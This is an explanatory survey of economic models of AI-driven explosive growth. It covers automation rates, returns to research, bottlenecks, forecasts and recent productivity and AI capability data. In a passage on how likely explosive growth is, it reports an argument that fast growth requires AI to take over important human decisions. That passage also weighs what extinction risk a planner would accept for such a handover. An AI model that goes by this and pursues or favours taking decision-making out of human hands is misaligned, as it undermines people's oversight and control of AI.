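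Computing grew that quickly while it was a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at under 2 percent of US GDP, so output from the rest of the economy funded the expansion. If computers and robots made up most of the economy, their own output would have to fund their growth. For 25 percent growth with 5 percent depreciation, the saving rate times *Y/K* must be 0.30, about five times its present value, and the history of chips doesn't show that it would rise that far. Growiec and Prettner say, though, that growth would rise with the saving rate.

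Trammell and Korinek reach 20 percent growth another way, by adding an input in fixed supply, such as land. If technology improves steadily, growth settles at the rate of that improvement divided by the fixed input's share of output. When technology improves 1 percent a year, a 5 percent share gives 20 percent growth and a 10 percent share gives 10 percent. But an economy like Jones and Tonetti's, starting from 3 percent growth, would take about a century to reach even 10 percent on the way to 20.

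### AI that produces ideas

Machine-building gives a steady growth rate unless machines also improve, and research is what improves them. The idea production function is the earlier equation for the growth of knowledge with one exponent, λ, added:

$$g_A = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, and the constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β, which is 1 − φ in the earlier notation, measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. The ratio *r* = λ/β measures the returns to research. If research effort permanently doubles, technology eventually doubles *r* times.

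In 2020, Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* at about one-third for the US economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's φ of −2 implies the same value.

Suppose AI does all research, production still needs people, and a fixed share of output pays for research. Output then rises in step with technology, so one doubling of technology also doubles research effort. That leads to *r* further doublings of technology, which lead to *r*² more. If *r* is one-third, the total is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 doublings, so the feedback adds half a doubling and then fades. If *r* is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates without limit.

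Automating production as well makes acceleration much easier. Let *d* be the number of doublings of output that come from doubling everything money can buy, with technology unchanged. When output doubles, the economy can afford twice the machines, which yields *d* doublings, and twice the research, which eventually yields *r* more. Growth accelerates if these add up to more than the doubling that paid for them:

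$$r + d > 1$$

This is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, and a formula in Trammell and Korinek's review reduces to it.

| What machines can do | *d* | Returns to research needed |
|---|---|---|
| All research, but production still depends on people | 0 | above 1 |
| All research, with capital keeping its present one-third weight in production | 0.33 | above 0.67 |
| All research and production, with a fixed resource taking 5 percent of output | 0.95 | above 0.05 |
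| All research and production, with nothing in fixed supply | 1 | above 0 |

With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32, growth accelerates only if *d* is above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think this condition is easy to meet, since studies of present-day economies put the combined returns to labour and capital well above 0.68. But it is easy to meet only if machines can supply the labour. The one-third weight in the second row also assumes that σ equals 1, so that capital keeps its weight however much of it there is. If σ is lower, the supply of people increasingly limits output as capital accumulates, and the economy moves towards the case in the first row.

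Estimates of *r* collected by Trammell and Korinek vary more than estimates of *d*. The estimate for the whole economy rises from one-third to three-fifths after a correction for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expands. The correction is appropriate for AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model instead of hiring less able people. For computer chips, *r* is near 5, assuming chip research gained nothing from advances elsewhere. For AI software, *r* is above 1, though the estimate leaves out other inputs, such as the computing used in experiments.

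This kind of accelerating growth passes through 20 to 30 percent a year and keeps rising. Each doubling of output takes less time than the last, and in the equations output becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. The equations don't determine where physical limits would stop the acceleration.

The sources disagree about whether automating research alone would be enough. Growiec and Prettner cite earlier work by Growiec in which full automation of either production or research leads to a singularity. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might bring only a burst. By their estimate, the Nvidia chips existing in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If *r* is below 1, the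 burst fades, but it could last long enough to yield machines that automate production too.

### A singularity within six years

The single-equation version treats research as one activity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) split it into sectors, where progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve chips. Those better chips then run more software researchers. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

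In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

A rough example shows how automating 5 percent of chip research can matter. Suppose the returns to software research were 0.8, meaning that doubling the number of AI researchers brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. That is too low for software to take off alone. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where returns are 5, the same doubling brings 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, doublings of chip performance. Together these raise the number of AI researchers by 1.05 doublings, which is more than the initial doubling. Without the chip research, each round of growth would be smaller than the last and the process would die out.

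The example depends on σ being 1 within chip research, which keeps the weight of AI's 5 percent constant however cheap AI becomes. If some human steps were essential, that weight would shrink as AI got cheaper. Davidson and colleagues report that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. So AI's share probably can't stay at 5 percent for long, and the simulation is closer to full automation than its headline suggests.

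Trammell and Korinek review several other models of research that give a very different answer. In one, progress depends on experiments that must be done in sequence, which limits growth no matter how many researchers there are. AI would bring growth to that limit sooner and might raise the limit by running larger and better-connected systems, but nobody knows by how much.

In a second group of models, a company funds research because it expects to profit until a better product replaces its own. If innovations came fast enough, that period would shrink to nothing, and the company would have no incentive to fund research. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, growth even falls when AI automates part of research. This argument is weaker for governments, or for a company that expects to own all the successive improvements.

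A third doubt is that new ideas may need data that only real economic activity produces. If so, research can't run far ahead of the economy, however many virtual researchers there are.

### Where does the fast growth disappear?

Five assumptions do most of the work in these models.

| Assumption | Range in the literature | Where growth of 20 to 30 percent disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.3 to 0.87 | Below about 1/3, if people keep a quarter of the tasks |
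| Share of tasks that machines do | 75 to 100 percent | At 95 percent, 30 percent growth lasts 4 to 14 years when σ is 0.3 |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.32 to about 5 | Below 1 if only research is automatic; below 1 − *d* otherwise |
| Saving rate | 20 to 56 percent | Below 36 percent for 20 percent growth and 50 percent for 30, when *Y/K* is 0.7 |
| Delay in building machines | Months to a decade | Above about four years, for an economy that would otherwise grow 35 percent |

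The first two entries depend on each other. If machines do every task, σ drops out. If people keep a fraction *f* of the tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises by a one-time factor that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate as

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With 5 percent of tasks left unautomated and σ at 0.3, the factor is 72. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 3.6 for the same economy because it leaves displaced workers idle. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all of these workers move into the remaining 5 percent of tasks and do them as well as anyone, which would require office workers to become good nurses and kindergarten teachers. The true factor is presumably between 3.6 and 72.

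At 30 percent growth a year, a 72-fold gain would be complete in about 14 years and a 3.6-fold gain in about four. If the bottlenecks eased slowly and the 72-fold gain took 40 years, it would add about 11 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider σ below one-third implausible, and cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole in the US economy today. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 measures how easily one task replaces another, which is the quantity the formula uses. It is just below the level at which Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks could block explosive growth. Even there, with a quarter of tasks left to people, their formula gives about an eightfold rise in output, which would be explosive if it came within a decade.

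The formula also assumes that machines can supply unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that this exaggerates the gain. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips could run 10 million in early 2026. If the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, that number would match the American labour force of 165 million in a little over three years.

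Growth of 20 to 30 percent a year in power plants, factories and robots would have no precedent. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year while it caught up with richer countries, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the record for a single year at about 15 percent. They argue that doubling that record is not far-fetched if AI also helps with the building.

Delays reduce growth substantially in their own model, where investment moves towards its desired level with an average lag. Ignoring depreciation, an economy that would grow 35 percent a year without a lag grows 27 percent with a lag of one year, 21 percent with three years and 14 percent with ten. Software can spread within months, but a chip factory or a power plant takes years to build.

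Epoch AI, the research institute behind Erdil and Besiroglu's review, built a similar friction into GATE, a simulation model released in 2025. GATE links spending on computing to the share of tasks that AI can do. Investors in the model choose how much to build, and rapid expansion costs them more than slow expansion. The link from computing to tasks is the most speculative part of the model because, as with Korinek and Suh's ranking of tasks, nobody has observed how much computing the hardest human tasks require.

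### How likely is explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons explosive growth might not happen even if AI can do most or all work, and estimated the probability that each would prevent it. They gave 10 to 33 percent each to regulation, inputs that nobody can expand, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics. They gave 1 to 10 percent each to unexpectedly hard research, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of past inventions to raise growth, and physical limits. Overall, they judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not if such AI arrives.

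If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them held would be only about a quarter at the midpoints of those ranges. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is more optimistic because they expect the objections to tend to succeed or fail together. They argue that very capable AI would find ways around many bottlenecks at once, and that several objections require a low σ. This is reasonable, but they don't quantify the correlation their estimate depends on.

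Growiec and Prettner add the condition that AI must take over the important decisions. Production needs decisions from managers, politicians and generals, and if people go on making them, those decisions become the scarce task that limits growth. In their framework, an economy can grow 20 to 30 percent a year only after this takeover, and extinction risk from AI also arises only after it, so people can't have the growth without the risk. They doubt that people could refuse both for long, because firms and armies that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't.

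The bottleneck formula suggests that growth could be rapid for several years without full automation. If human decisions make up 1 percent of all tasks and machines do the rest, output rises about sevenfold at σ = 0.3, even if nobody else finds work. That is enough for six or seven years of 30 percent growth with people still in charge. If growth then returned to 2 percent, a benchmark planner with γ = 2 who already had the sevenfold gain would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.8 percent to hand over the remaining decisions and grow at 30 percent forever. Under log utility, the planner would accept up to 58 percent.

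## How many years would the speed-up take to build?

Growth of 20 or 30 percent a year requires machines that can do nearly every task, but machines take over tasks gradually. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of that process to American data since 1950 and used it to simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth stays at or below about 3 percent a year until 2080. If every industry starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 10 percent a year in the 2030s.

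### Why better machines are not enough

Capital earned 42 percent of the income of American private businesses in 2023. If every machine became infinitely productive overnight at the tasks it already does, and people kept doing their current tasks, output would rise by a limited amount. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the formula for infinite automation gives a rise of about 26 percent, or roughly twelve years of ordinary growth. Better machines would then add nothing, because output would depend entirely on the tasks that people still do.

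Growth continues only if machines also take over more tasks. As long as capital's share of income stays roughly stable, income per person in the model grows at about

$$g \approx h + z + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

Here *h* is how fast people get better at their tasks, *z* covers other influences on productivity, and *x* is the automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti put *h* at 0.5 percent, *z* at −0.6 percent and *x* at 1.7 percent. With σ at 0.3, growth is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.7/0.7, or 2.3 percent. Nearly all of it comes from automation, which lets people concentrate on fewer tasks.

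Jones and Tonetti assume that *z* fades to zero. Growth of 10 percent would then require an automation rate of about 6.7 percent a year, four times the historical rate of 1.7 percent. At that faster rate, machines would halve the list of human tasks in ten years instead of 41.

An automation rate that high is hard to reach even with rapid progress in machines, because the remaining tasks suit machines less and less. In the fitted model, machines must become about 3.5 percent cheaper relative to people to take over each further 1 percent of the remaining tasks.

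### How ideas and automation feed each other

Growth can still accelerate through what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, in which automation funds research that makes more automation worthwhile. Firms in their model spend a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines better at every task and people slightly better too. Once a machine does a task more cheaply than a person, firms switch to the machine, which raises output and therefore the research budget.

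To see how strong this feedback is, suppose output is 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Research spending is then also 1 percent higher, which eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas, since Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get much harder to find. With the model fitted to American business as a whole, those extra ideas eventually raise output by 0.95 percent, after machines have taken over more tasks and firms have built more capital. That gain raises research spending again, which starts another, slightly smaller round. With the model fitted to the computer industry, the same 1 percent increase eventually leads to a gain of 2.06 percent, and each round is larger than the last.

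If this return, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ, is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing 1 percent a year, that rate is 19 percent, though this estimate is not very informative because 0.95 is so close to 1. The value of 0.95 is based on capital's share of income settling at 36 percent. At 42 percent, the share in 2023, Φ would be 1.16 and growth would eventually explode.

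The explosion would be very far off, though. An approximation in the paper's appendix gives the wait until income becomes infinite as

$$t_\infty = \frac{1}{(\Phi - 1)\,g_0}$$

where *g*₀ is growth at the start. With Φ at 1.16 and growth starting at 2 percent, the wait is about 300 years. For the computer version, which starts at 4.2 percent, it is 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40, because weak links slow the early rounds.

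### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

The simulations depend heavily on the automation rate, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks, such as assembling engines or installing windshields for carmakers. Each task had to be something that people could do and that the industry already did in 1950. The tool then estimated what share of each task machines did in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged these shares, weighting all tasks equally.

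By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67 percent to 19 percent, a decline of 1.7 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The instructions they published for the motor industry also ask what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from agriculture. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, reports that machines improved 5 percent a year faster than people. By March the estimate had fallen to 3.6 points.

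If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation would then account for almost none of past productivity growth, and there would be little reason to use this model for forecasting.

### Two futures

The two versions differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The business version uses the 3.6-point lead. The computer version gives machines in every industry the 9.5-point lead they have had in making computers and electronics. Jones and Tonetti describe the computer version as a break with the past.

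The results have changed between versions. The table compares Jones's slides from February 2026, the paper's March draft and Jones's slides from 1 May. The slides mark points on the curves without dating them, so some dates are inferred from the March text and from the fit between growth and income.

| | February | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business version: growth in 2060 | | 2.5% | 2.6% |
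| Business version: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Business version: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Business version: income above trend in 2080 | 55% | 35% | 38% |
| Computer version: growth in 2030 | | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer version: growth in 2040 | | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computer version: income in 2050, as a multiple of trend | | 7.4 | 23.5 |

In November 2026, Jones and Tonetti reissued the paper as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, so the numbers may have changed again.

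According to the March draft's introduction, growth in the business version doesn't reach 2.5 percent until 2075. But if growth climbed steadily from 2 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075, income in 2060 would be about 7 percent above trend, not the 13 percent the draft gives. Growth of 2.5 percent by about 2060 fits the draft's income figures better.

The dates in the computer version need a larger correction. In the May figures, that simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7 percent, but American incomes have kept growing at about 2 percent. If, starting in 2027, the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, growth would reach 7.3 percent in 2037 and 13 percent in 2047.

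Jones and Tonetti also tried assuming that machines take over every task, never take over the last 3 percent, or keep getting closer to full automation without reaching it. In the business version, the three growth paths look the same for 75 years. In the computer version they separate much sooner. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls back to half a percent a year.

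*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will always have to check the work of machines, and that this would prevent a singularity even if it were only 1 percent of all work. That may be right about where growth ends, but the roughly sevenfold gain possible with 1 percent of tasks left to people would come first, so the argument is little help in estimating when the speed-up starts.

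### Electricity, computers and robots

Firms in the model switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a person, but real firms take much longer. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says that Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s and that electrification had transformed factories and city life about fifty years later. Redesigning the factories took decades.

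Computers followed a similar course. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026) cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They began to show up there in the mid-1990s. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) describes the surge that followed as brief. During the delay, offices needed spreadsheets, word processors and databases, and new ways of working to go with them, according to the blog survival8's (2026) write-up of a talk by Jones. Jones's slides put the process at 50 years for both electricity and computers. His newer example is the self-driving car, which is still far from replacing human drivers more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

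The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the early phase of such a transition the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company moves 3 percent of its staff from serving customers to redesigning how it works. Its output falls by about 3 percent, and because national accounts mostly don't count the redesign as output, its measured productivity falls too. If the redesign later raises output by 10 percent, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Part of the dip is an accounting gap, since the company has built something valuable that the statistics miss. But for the benchmark planner the dip is real, because people have less to consume in the meantime. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) makes a related claim, that AI won't appear in productivity data until companies stop using it to cut costs and start building new things with it.

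Laws and professional rules add delays that better software can't remove. Clinical trials take years no matter how quickly AI designs the drug, and lawmakers have to change the law before a machine can sign a prescription or a building permit. Conversable Economist lists political change among the possible weak links.

Robots also take time to build. If factories made 1 million general-purpose robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 165 million, the size of the American labour force, in the eighth year. If they started with 100,000, it would take until the eleventh. Both cases assume that no robots wear out and count from the first year of production, which can't begin until someone has designed a robot worth making in those numbers.

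Adding all these delays to the business version would count some of them twice. Its automation rate comes from decades in which firms were slow to reorganise and regulators were slow to approve, so the 1.7 percent already includes ordinary delays. Delays matter much more for the computer version, which takes its rate from an unusually fast industry, and for the models of full automation, which mostly assume no delay.

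### Does a list of old tasks understate AI?

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that the historical record is the wrong guide. Past machines each did one thing, so automation advanced task by task and left a long tail of difficult work. AI systems can now carry what they learn from one task to another, and Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely reflect the change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Under the growth rule above, with σ at 0.3, 30 percent growth means machines take over about 21 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That is twelve times the historical rate for business and about five times the rate for the computer industry.

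Jones and Tonetti's data give the objection some support. The automation rate in the software industry rose substantially over time, to more than 4 percent a year, and their estimates end before chatbots existed.

Some theory also supports the idea that automation can spread. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models an economy in which doing a task generates data that helps automate similar tasks. Automation can then spread from task to task even where tasks are not weak links for one another. But the paper also describes a closely connected core of industries with only weak spillovers to the rest of the economy. If that is accurate, fast automation in software would be a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or building sites will automate.

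Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks alike, although firms would surely aim their research at the bottlenecks. They have a large incentive to do so. People do 19 percent of the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's data and earn 58 percent of the income, so an average human task costs firms about six times as much as an automated one. Coey also notes that the model does not separately include AI that improves AI, and that the parameters behind the flywheel may change if AI makes research easier.

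Changing those parameters alone would not bring the speed-up much closer. If ideas got harder to find more slowly, with φ at −1 instead of −2, Φ in the business version would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. Growth would then eventually explode, but the appendix formula still gives a wait of about 115 years, because an economy that starts at 2 percent growth goes through the early rounds slowly. Another of Coey's suggestions, that firms could build digital workers the way they build machines, would matter more, because the supply of labour for the remaining tasks could then grow quickly, at least for tasks that don't require a physical body.

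Jones and Tonetti answer some of this. Their fixed list of tasks leaves room for new methods, because they treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task. People have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions. They offer the computer version in case AI is different, and they regard the two versions as extremes, with the likely future between them.

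The reply is a good answer to the charge of ignoring a break with the past. It is a weaker answer to Bayesian Investor, because the history of one industry can't set an upper limit on a technology that learns new tasks by itself. But nobody has yet observed an economy-wide automation rate anywhere near 21 percent.

In his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* essay, Jones looks 25 to 30 years ahead and considers both fast growth and business as usual possible. According to the Chinese translation published by Huxiu, growth could eventually exceed 5 percent if AI removes almost all the weak links. In his slides, Jones argues that a change can be enormous even if it takes 30 years instead of five, and that AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. According to an author's note, he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as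 a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.

### Steps, ramps and S-curves

A modeller has to turn all this into a growth rate for every year. In the benchmark, growth jumps from 2 percent to 10 percent on the first day. The simplest alternative is a jump that comes later.

A straight ramp raises growth by the same amount each year until it reaches full strength after *T* years:

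$$g(t) = 2\% + 8\% \times \frac{t}{T} \quad \text{for } t \le T$$

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

$$g(t) = 2\% + \frac{8\%}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

Half of the boost has arrived by year *m*, and *k* sets how abrupt the change is. The table shows consumption as a multiple of what it would be without AI. The ramp takes 30 years. The S-curve reaches half of the boost in year 15 and takes 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of it.

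| Year | Step today | Step in year 15 | Ramp over 30 years | S-curve around year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 55 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The three delayed paths meet in year 30 and nearly coincide afterward. The midpoint of the build-up matters most, so a modeller who knows it can use a simple step at that date with little loss of accuracy. All three paths lower the benchmark's log-utility cutoff from 36 percent to about 30 percent.

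The S-curve is also easy to apply to the wrong quantity. Historians of technology usually draw it for adoption, the share of firms that have switched to electricity or computers. If income follows adoption, the level of income traces an S, and the boost to growth rises and then falls to zero once the last firms have switched. A 7 percent gain in income, the size of Goldman's forecast, spread along the S-curve in the table would add at most about 0.4 points to yearly growth, around year 15, and almost nothing after year 30. An S-curve in the growth rate would mean that growth stays high forever, and the history of electricity and computers gives no example of that.

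These shapes don't fit Jones and Tonetti's results or the models of accelerating growth well, because the growth rates in both rise faster and faster. In the computer version, growth goes up by 2.6 percentage points in the first decade and by 5.7 in the second. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) derives the path of automation from computing power and better algorithms instead of assuming a shape, though the link between these inputs and automation is speculative.

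### When would growth pass 10 percent?

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that little of the disagreement about timing concerns AI itself. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, yet they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable expectation, because AI will affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

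The people they argue against expect the speed-up much earlier. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth first passes 10 percent |
|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | by 2030 |
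| Aschenbrenner | by about 2034 |
| Douglas | in the 2030s |
| Bayesian Investor | before 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer version | about 2035, or 2042 if it starts in 2027 |
| Moll and Imas | not before 2036 to 2041 |
| Jones and Tonetti, business version | after 2100 |

The computer version, once corrected for its late start, is compatible with what Moll and Imas expect. The business version differs most from the others. In it, growth is about 2.2 percent by 2037, while Moll and Imas expect roughly twice that and the late-starting computer version gives 7.3 percent. A few years of growth above 4 percent in the mid-2030s, outside a recovery from recession, would be hard to reconcile with the business version.

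The automation rate should rise before growth does. Anyone could repeat Jones and Tonetti's ChatGPT exercise industry by industry with data up to 2026. A rate well above 4 percent outside software would be evidence for the earlier dates.

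## What do current data and forecasts say about the size of the boost?

American GDP is growing by about 2.6 percent in 2026, and big American banks expect 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026), a Chinese report on forecasts that Bloomberg collected. These rates are far below 10 percent. The banks still call AI the main driver of the economy because companies are spending so much on it.

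Spending on AI can raise GDP even if AI itself is useless. A company that builds a data centre pays builders and electricians, and their work counts as output whatever the computers do later. The growth figure in a growth-versus-risk model instead refers to the extra goods and services the economy can produce because AI helps or replaces workers.

### What the building boom has added

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect of the spending alone by running the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy with and without the extra investment in data centres and their equipment. That investment began to exceed its old trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess was 1.3 percent of GDP. With the extra investment, the simulated economy was only about 0.3 percent larger.

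Imports explain most of the gap. When an American firm buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found a large boost to demand in the 2025 national accounts, but a smaller one to GDP growth after subtracting imports.

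The boom in AI shares roughly doubles the effect, to 0.6 percent, because households spend more when their portfolios rise. Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gain. In the simulation, if the AI buildout stopped and the share gains vanished, this would roughly reverse the effect, lowering growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

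Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gives a much larger estimate for recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). On Furman's definition, the extra spending took more than two years to reach 1.3 percent of GDP, so it rose by about 0.6 points a year even before subtracting imports. Slok must be counting more than data centres, using a shorter period, or both.

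The benchmark planner should ignore all of these numbers, including Furman's, because a demand boost only puts idle workers and machines to use for a while. The Fed also raises interest rates to limit the boost when the economy is already near full employment, as Furman says it is. AI spending matters more for near-term forecasts. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports on a regular *Financial Times* and University of Chicago survey of macroeconomists. Their most common answer is that the next recession will start in 2029 or later, and they see a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. The biggest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. Even if they spent all of it in the United States, it would directly add at most about 0.4 percent to American GDP at Furman's import share.

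### The productivity figures

US labour productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1 percent over the whole year to that quarter. Furman's average for the years since the end of 2019 is also 2.1 percent, so the latest year looks typical of the period.

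The average is well above the pace of the 2010s, and some people credit AI. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment or work their staff harder. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the effect of added equipment, and the San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that his own figure for TFP growth in 2026 was negative.

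These measures are noisy and statisticians revise them heavily, so 0.07 percent doesn't prove that AI has added nothing. Weak growth elsewhere in the economy that year could easily offset a gain of a few tenths of a point, but it would be much less likely to offset a gain of two points.

Furman guesses, in the same Yicai article, that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the gain is roughly 0.14 points a year. That is close to Acemoglu's main forecast, the most pessimistic of the well-known ones, which is about 0.12 points a year when restated as labour productivity. But his forecast is an average over a decade, and adoption is usually slowest at the start, so matching it this early suggests that the average for the full decade will exceed his forecast.

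Furman expects productivity to grow about 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, and rejects the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If that extra percentage point lasted a decade and raised consumption growth by the same amount, it would justify an extinction risk of 0.6 to 1.3 percent in the benchmark, depending on γ.

### What the systems can do

Measures of ability give a very different impression. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and sees which ones a model can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November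 2026, on new and harder tasks, with the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that pace the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027 and a working year by late 2028. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran an earlier version of the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

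The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026.

AI also appears to be speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) puts the plausible range at about 1.3 to 3 times and says most of the speed-up is probably due to AI doing research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI with little human help.) Outsiders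 can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson says he now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because laboratories need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow them later. A doubling of speed so far is, however, evidence against the view that the shortage slows them immediately.

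Even if all of this is right, it would add little to GDP directly. AI laboratories are a small industry, and Hulten's theorem implies that doubling the speed of a small industry raises total output only slightly. Any large effect has to come from the use of better models in other industries.

### Why ability can run ahead of output

A client who hires freelancers can try an AI agent first, check the result, and hire a person if the work isn't good enough. Suppose a freelancer charges $100, checking costs $10, and the agent costs almost nothing. If the agent succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, the client pays $10 for checking and an average of $97.50 for freelancers, which is $7.50 more than hiring a freelancer from the start. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the average total falls to $68.70, a saving of nearly a third.

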